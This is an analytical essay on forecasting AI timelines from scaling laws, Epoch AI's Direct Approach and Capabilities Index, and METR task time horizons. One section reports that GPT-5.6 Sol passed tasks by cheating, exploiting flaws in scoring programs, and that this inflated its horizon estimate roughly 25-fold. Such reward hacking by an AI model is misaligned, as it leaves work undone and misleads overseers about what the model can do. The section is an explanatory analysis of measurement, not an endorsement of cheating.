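In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into model size rather than more training text. With ten times the compute, they advised using 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

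"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to how they trained their models. They used the same training length for every model, and the same schedule for reducing the size of the weight adjustments. A model stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for that stopping point, so their results made short training runs look worse than they were. Many of their models were also very small.

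Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing two models that used about the same training compute. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, the new model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

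The advice was sound, but some of the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to this data and got noticeably different constants. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new ones implied 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla was trained with and about what the original paper's other two methods gave.

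Besiroglu and colleagues identified two causes. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely in print, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as the team later confirmed. The early stop also explained the paper's narrow margins of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs rather than the few hundred the team had.

### What a hundredfold increase achieves

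The table compares Chinchilla with a model that has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times as much text, which takes 100 times as much compute. It uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7).

| Part of the loss | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
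| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the total loss falls from 1.97 to 1.89. The two teams' estimates of the loss that scaling cannot remove differ by about 0.13, as much as the whole improvement in the table.

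A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (geometric mean), and a model with a loss of 1.81 gives it about 16%. We can't tell from these probabilities whether the larger model can find a security flaw that the smaller one misses, or whether it can run an experiment without help.

Loss is hard to translate into abilities, partly because it is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. A model that gets one digit wrong in a long calculation has almost the same loss as one that gets every digit right, but its answer is wrong. Two models can also have the same average loss even though one is better at code and the other at fiction.

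### Turning loss into a date

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made the most direct attempt to link loss to transformative AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assumed that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if a skilled judge cannot tell their work apart. They then asked how much of a model's output a judge would need to see to tell the difference. Nearly all chess games are shorter than 250 moves, so if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to distinguish a model from another grandmaster, the model must play at about grandmaster level.

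The loss formula gives an estimate of how much text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. If E is the unpredictability of human text, then L − E is the evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. For Chinchilla, this is about 0.25 per token. A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), and so needs about nine tokens. Epoch AI's staff guessed, as a median, that a person would need 53 times as much text, or about 470 tokens. The same multiplier gives about 940 tokens for the model with 100 times the compute.

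Epoch AI chose scientific papers as its example of work that would be transformative if AI could produce it. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. By the same simplified calculation, a human judge would need about that much text to tell a model's writing from a person's once L − E fell to about 0.02. With Hoffmann's published constants, and if model size and training text grow equally, this takes about 17 million times Chinchilla's compute, or 10^31 FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, it takes about 80,000 times, or 5 × 10^28. The two fits use largely the same experiments, but the compute they imply for transformative AI differs about 200-fold.

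Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turned a compute requirement like this into a date. It estimated the effective compute available each year from projections of training investment, computing prices and algorithmic progress. It dated the arrival of transformative AI (on the industrial-revolution definition) to when the available compute exceeded the requirement. The median year was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI said these figures illustrated what extrapolation implies and weren't its authors' overall views.

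The median depended heavily on inputs other than the loss law, which was the same in all the estimates below. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took an earlier version of the model, with a median of 2036, and replaced some of its inputs with forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament. The experts' inputs moved the median to 2052, and the superforecasters' moved it to 2065. Epoch AI later raised its own assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress, among other changes, and its median moved to 2029.

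The tournament's forecasters thought transformative AI by 2070 was much less likely than the model implied, even when the model used their own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance, but superforecasters surveyed directly gave 3.75%. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%.

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post that set out the idea, raised a more basic objection. E is the limit that one kind of network approaches when trained in one way on one set of text, and another kind might approach a different limit. If so, E need not equal the unpredictability of human writing, and a model that came close to E might still be easy to tell from a person. The two fits give different values of E, which makes this objection harder to dismiss.

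The assumption about competence also does not hold in reverse. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves no human would make, so AI might become transformative long before it could pass for a human expert. For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu treated their compute requirement as an upper bound. That bound becomes less informative as developers rely more on RL and less on imitation.

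### When task scores follow loss

Predicting how larger models will score on an existing benchmark is less ambitious than predicting transformative AI. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how well loss predicts these scores. It takes results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and checks whether the scores on each task follow a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss.

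Scores improved predictably as loss improved on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On some of the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Some showed no trend, or were so noisy that any trend was hard to see. On others, called "breakthrough" tasks, models stayed near the level of guessing for a long time and then improved sharply.

The relationship between a model's loss and its abilities can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Researchers can't fairly compare the training losses of models that learned from different texts, so they test all the models on the same separate text. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, and compared their losses with their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When loss was measured on C4, both groups of models followed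 the same trend. When it was measured on a collection of computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it with HellaSwag.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better than C4 when loss was measured on C4, but worse when loss was measured on code.

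Small changes in the experiment also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with a second team's on ten tasks that both had used, and three showed clearly different patterns. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second set because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

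The 39% figure applies to these 46 tasks and one family of curves, and would differ for another selection. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects, which may share biases, and they thought better methods might make scores easier to predict. Even so, the reversals they found show that a forecaster can't assume lower loss means a higher score on any particular task.

### Regular trends under controlled conditions

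Researchers at Apple got much tidier results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models in 130 experiments, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They predicted scores on 12 popular benchmarks directly from training compute, without using loss at all. For models with the same ratio of text to parameters, the scores fitted a short formula:

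−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of questions the model gets right, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. A and α differ between benchmarks and are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the loss law.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model gets 10% of the answers right. Successive tenfold increases in compute would then raise the score to 23%, 40%, 56%, 69% and 79%. Someone who plotted only the first few scores might think the ability was improving faster and faster, even though the same formula produces all of them.

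For the main test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their lower-compute runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The predictions were worse when they estimated loss first and then converted it into a score, because the errors in the two steps add up.

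A timeline forecaster faces much harder conditions than these. The largest run used about a fifteenth of the compute used for Chinchilla three years earlier. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded any result less than five points above chance from the fit, because such results are noisy. That is reasonable for a benchmark on which small models already do fairly well, but it means nobody could use the formula to forecast an ability that no model has yet shown. For some tasks, forecasts may work over a greater range of compute. As Krajewski and colleagues note, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, although individual problems didn't always follow the trend.

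In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's scores from its earlier scores and its loss on each of 256,000 separate tokens, instead of its average loss. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss.

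Hu and colleagues also tested two versions of their network. They gave one only past scores, and the other both past scores and the average loss over all tokens. The version without average loss was more accurate on eight of ten well-known benchmarks. Their method uses the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest, so it is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to continue a run than to someone forecasting models that nobody has begun to train.

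### The best score at each level of compute

The Apple team and Lourie's team both studied how a typical model improves. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead studied how well the best models do with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many shared a base model with others but had been trained further by different developers. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models beat.

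This upper boundary was much more regular than the scores of individual models. Among models that had only been pretrained, one trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less. The boundary for fully trained models rose steadily with compute along an S-shaped curve.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the boundary moved over time. They fitted it to one group of models and compared it with models from the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute. The boundary also moved somewhat on an instruction-following test.

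A comparison with the pretraining-only models suggests why. They were already close to the boundary on tests that mostly require knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Most of the ability in those two areas therefore came from later training, whose compute the analysis doesn't count. A forecaster who tracks only pretraining compute would be most likely to underestimate progress in reasoning, which matters more than general knowledge for automating research. Separate experiments study how RL improves with scale.

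The check covered only levels of compute that both groups of models had reached. It gives some evidence that the relationship between compute and top scores lasts for a few months, but none about models larger than those already tested.

The three studies answer different questions, so their findings don't conflict.

| Study | What it predicts from | Which models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
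| Lourie and colleagues | Loss on a chosen text | Two existing sets, trained on several collections of text | 18 of 46 tasks follow a simple trend |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute | 130 runs by one team | Average error of two points, at up to 6.7 times the compute |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining compute | Thousands of public models | Top scores stable on four of six tasks |

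Krajewski and colleagues kept nearly everything constant, which removed the differences in text and test format that caused problems for Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues also used an S-shaped curve, which can fit some tasks that a straight line can't, perhaps including some of the "breakthrough" ones. Zhang and colleagues let every detail of training vary, but they looked only at the best-performing models, which excluded those that did badly for reasons unrelated to compute.

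A company that controls its own training can therefore predict many of its next model's benchmark scores fairly well. Prediction is harder for an outsider, who can expect to predict the best score across the industry more accurately than the score of any one model. Neither can predict much about abilities that have no good benchmark, such as judging which research idea is worth a year's work.

### One scale for many benchmarks

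Single benchmarks are also poor guides to long trends. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it can't measure further progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Results from models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they have no benchmark in common.

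The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents in full, resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark results alone, without using release dates or compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has an ECI of 150.

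Those two models are 20 points and about 14 months apart, a rate of roughly 17 points a year. Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

How much a 14-point gain raises a model's score depends on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale but different slopes. A model needs about 35 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent rate, that improvement would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

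The index is smooth partly because it averages 41 benchmarks, so it would barely move if models suddenly mastered one of them. Models with very different strengths can also get the same index value. Suppose two benchmarks have equal difficulty and slope, but one tests programming and the other tests scientific judgment. A model that scores 50% on both would get about the same index value as one that scores 80% on programming and 20% on judgment. The second model could already be writing most of a laboratory's code, while an alignment team might be able to trust the first with very little.

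Epoch AI recognises the problem and publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one. It also adds human test-takers to the data, and they fit badly on a single scale because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. So no single ECI score corresponds to "human level", even if the ECI keeps rising in a straight line.

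The ECI's units are also partly a matter of convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the step from 140 to 150 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 150 to 160, just as equal steps in IQ need not be equal steps in intelligence. The post adds that people design new benchmarks around what current models can almost do. If this distorts several measures in the same way, the faster progress since 2024 that appears in both the ECI and task time horizons is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

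An index like this is still more useful than loss for detecting a change of pace, because companies seldom publish comparable losses and the ECI includes a model's gains from RL. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using it to spot a sudden acceleration, such as one that might follow if AI began to automate AI research. The index could show that the pace had changed, but a forecaster would need other evidence to find out why.

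### What a more exact loss law would add

Researchers are still improving the loss law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula described the original experiments well, but that its predictions for larger models got worse as the gap in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Hoffmann and Kaplan formulas. On one set of experiments, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula (0.47 against 1.48), but on the most distant predictions in that set, the two formulas' errors were almost equal (2.32 against 2.46).

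A better formula may not be enough, because several sets of constants can fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of experiments, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute implied for the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of experiments. Some of this difference arose because the fitting programs had stopped before reaching the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

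Companies planning their next training run would gain the most from a reliable way to predict loss from training compute. They could choose the model's size and data with more confidence, and treat a loss well above the prediction as a sign of a fault in the run. Outsiders could better estimate how quickly the returns to pretraining are shrinking, which affects how long companies will keep paying for larger runs.

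The gain for a timeline would be much smaller. In the Direct Approach, doubling the length of text that can fool a judge means halving L − E, which takes roughly 100 times the compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the length that would make AI transformative runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. That is almost seven doublings, so the compute requirement varies by about 13 powers of ten, even if the loss law is exactly right. The 200-fold disagreement between the Hoffmann and Besiroglu constants is a little over two powers of ten. The true uncertainty about the law is probably larger, since it has to be extrapolated so far beyond the data, but Barnett and Besiroglu also thought the required length was the bigger unknown.

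They suggested an experiment to measure another of the unknowns, how much slower people are than an ideal judge at telling whether a person or a model wrote a text. Volunteers would uncover the text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure. Epoch AI's staff thought people were most likely between about 10 and 290 times slower, a range that accounts for nine or ten powers of ten in the compute requirement. If the method is sound, timing these readers could narrow its forecast more than a perfect loss law would.

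## Task time horizons

METR also times people, but on work that AI might take over, so that it can express a model's time horizon in hours of skilled human work. Hours are easier to interpret than units of loss or points on an index. The horizons of leading models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes that praise in *Against the METR graph*, but he thinks the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace human workers.

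### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks that vary greatly in length. The original set, described in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, included 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Its longest tasks were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The version METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

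METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits them mainly through its staff's professional networks. They need a degree from a leading university or more than three years of relevant work, and must pass a qualifying task. On average they have about five years of experience.

About four people typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Excluding failed attempts tends to make the recorded times too short, because people who would have needed longest often give up. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate.

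Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks several times without help and records how often it succeeds. It ignores how long the model takes. It then fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the probability that the model completes it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. METR estimates α and β for each model. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

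METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply that β is about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. Extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

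Nobody should take those last two numbers literally, but they support Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. An employer who needs 99% reliability can't delegate five-hour tasks to a model with a five-hour horizon.

The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

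The trend line has to be fitted to many models because the horizon estimate for any one of them can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is two doublings in six months, or one every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With GPT-5 held at three hours, the doubling time could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months.

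### The November 2026 update

METR can only measure a model precisely if some tasks are too hard for it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about the limits of its abilities. David Rein of METR warned that the estimate of its time horizon was "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

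On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with a new suite of tasks, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

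METR's first study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it calculated 89 days for models released since 2024, though it later corrected a mistake in the fitting. Its latest estimate is about half the original and slightly longer than January's.

New tasks can also change what METR is measuring. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR acknowledged that replacing tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Adding much longer and messier tasks could change that quantity more.

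### Turning a horizon into a date

If models have a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, they are 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)) away from a month of work, or 167 hours. Reaching it would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 24 months at seven months per doubling. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
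|---|---|---|---|
| A week of work (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| A month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 24 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 | 72 |

The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, which at the faster rate makes a difference of nearly ten months to every date in the table. At that rate, a model at the top of the interval would be about six months from a month-long horizon, and one at the bottom would be more than 15 months away.

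The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks two doublings after they reach 50%, or about seven months later at the faster rate.

The choice of target matters even more. Someone who thinks AI will take over AI research when it can do a year's work, rather than a month's, will give a date 13 months later at the faster rate and 25 months later at the slower one.

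The table is less useful to the researcher with two job offers than it looks. Even its latest date, May 2032 for ten years of work at seven months per doubling, is more than four years before a ten-year theory begun in late 2026 would be complete. So if the trend continues and these horizons measure the abilities that make AI dangerous, the theory will be late at a doubling time of either 3.6 or seven months. The researcher would learn more from evidence on those two conditions than from a more precise doubling time. For a three-year project, the rate could matter a great deal, because year-long horizons would arrive in the middle of the project at the faster rate and some months after its end at the slower one.

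### Counting a pass that a model did not earn

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either estimate robust.

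A scoring rule could produce a ratio of about 25 because small changes in success on the longest tasks can move the horizon a long way. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, half of those passes come from cheating, and its odds of success fall with task length as gradually as those of Opus 4.5. If cheating counts as success, the model's 50% horizon is 32 hours. If it counts as failure, the success rate drops to 30% and the horizon to less than four hours, about an eighth as long.

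The higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was also an extrapolation. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours means only that the fitted curve was still above 50% at that length.

Someone delegating work should count cheating as failure, because the work is not done. That rule can underestimate what a model can do, since a model that couldn't cheat might have solved some of those tasks honestly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two scores are about 17 months apart on the trend line.

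By comparison, the mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was minor. METR had misapplied regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values (METR, 2026). Fixing this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress at the faster rate. In the same note, METR warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the suite.

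Cheating also affects the choice of alignment work, because it is the fault researchers worry about in RL on verifiable tasks. A forecaster may remove cheating attempts from the trend as noise, but an alignment team would want to study them.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well this holds for METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to the time people take. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount whenever that time doubles.

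This assumption was close to correct over most of the range, but difficulty hardly increased with task length between about two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

The flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided, so the re-analysis gives little reason to revise recent horizons.

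They also found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, almost exactly matched their own estimates of each model's ability. So the chart is a good record of how ability has grown on these tasks, even where minutes of human time are a poor unit for it.

The more serious problem for forecasts concerns tasks longer than 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate. If it levels off between 30 and 300 hours, models could reach month-long horizons soon after they pass 30 hours. If it rises steeply, the doubling time could lengthen even if the models' underlying improvement doesn't slow.

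Longer tasks are also harder to time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, and METR had measured only five of them. If METR's estimates for long tasks were all twice the true length, the horizons of the best models would be about twice their true values, but the growth rate among those models would be right. A bias that increased with task length would distort the growth rate as well. If each doubling in estimated length represented only 0.8 of a doubling in true length, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.5 months.

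Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also shows that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length reliably completes many of them and reliably fails many others, rather than having an even chance on each. When METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, the model either passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on task length. Marcus's complaint about reliability is therefore somewhat less serious for a user who can learn which tasks the model does reliably.

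*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another re-analysis of METR's runs, uses repeated attempts at the same task to help show whether a model becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. A success curve alone can't show this, because the same curve could arise if some tasks were harder than others. The answer could matter for month-long projects. A model that makes most of its fatal mistakes early has a better chance of finishing than one that is equally likely to fail in every hour.

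### Work that needs judgement

Automatic scoring lets METR test many models cheaply, but it excludes much of what researchers do. Witkin quotes METR as saying that, unlike real work, its tasks don't involve other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. METR also rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness". According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8.

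The November update included work that depends on judgement and has results that are slow or difficult to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models still showed signs of improvement. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Since none of the designs was useful, that bar is presumably lower than the one METR would set for a colleague. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade the answers, and a rating such as "borderline" can't be extrapolated the way a number of hours can.

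These two tasks resemble alignment research more than most coding problems do. The experimental team in the job example must invent tests that reveal something about a model, and the theorists must judge whether an abstract argument works. If models improve much faster at writing code than at either of these, AI could speed up the development of more powerful systems before it gives alignment researchers comparable help. METR's results are consistent with this, but they come from a small number of tasks and don't show how long such a gap would last.

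Some open-ended research produces a result that is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the speedrun to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget.

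METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, at a cost of about $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

The figure for human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR stressed that it is very uncertain. But unlike a pass mark, the measure shows whether further spending keeps producing results. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a test that only requires a working program may involve little such search. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a limited version of the speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments.

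### What happens on real research tasks

AI companies have begun publishing success rates for the agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) used by their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated rates for March and October.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's May result for Mythos Preview would suggest a success rate above 50% on all of these tasks. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, are badly misleading about AI's usefulness in research. He uses the internal data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and for failures of the agents' tools.

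Naam compares these with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. From this, he calculates that benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap at OpenAI stayed at a factor of 33, time horizons on real work would trail those on the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

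Some of the gap comes from differences in whose time is measured. METR times competent engineers who are new to the problem, while a company's researchers already know their own code and methods. Naam accepts that such experts might be up to ten times faster, but says this isn't enough to explain his results. If they are ten times faster, a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI, equivalent to about six months of progress, and if their advantage is smaller, the remaining gap is larger.

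The monthly success rates are also hard to compare because OpenAI did not give its agents the same tasks each month. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI warned that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The rates would understate the models' progress if employees moved on to harder work, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suit agents.

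OpenAI's four percentages also show how estimated growth can depend on the chosen success rate. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Fitting METR's formula to each month's pair of results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16.

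This calculation is crude, especially at 80%, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, it suggests that Naam and METR's defenders could both be partly right. Agents have improved quickly on long tasks, but success now depends less on task length, and many failures may have other causes.

Agents' success depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. A single time horizon averages over such differences. A laboratory could hand over most of its monitoring to agents long before its engineering, and an alignment team would need to know how well agents do alignment work in particular.

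METR has published many of these limitations itself, and a benchmark can show the direction of progress without matching the level of performance at work. But the limitations still undermine a forecast that treats a month-long benchmark horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for a month. Such a forecast needs the horizon on real research, and the public evidence for that covers less than a year at OpenAI and a single period at Google. Anthropic's data might help, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

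## Growth in compute and algorithms, and what a slowdown would reveal

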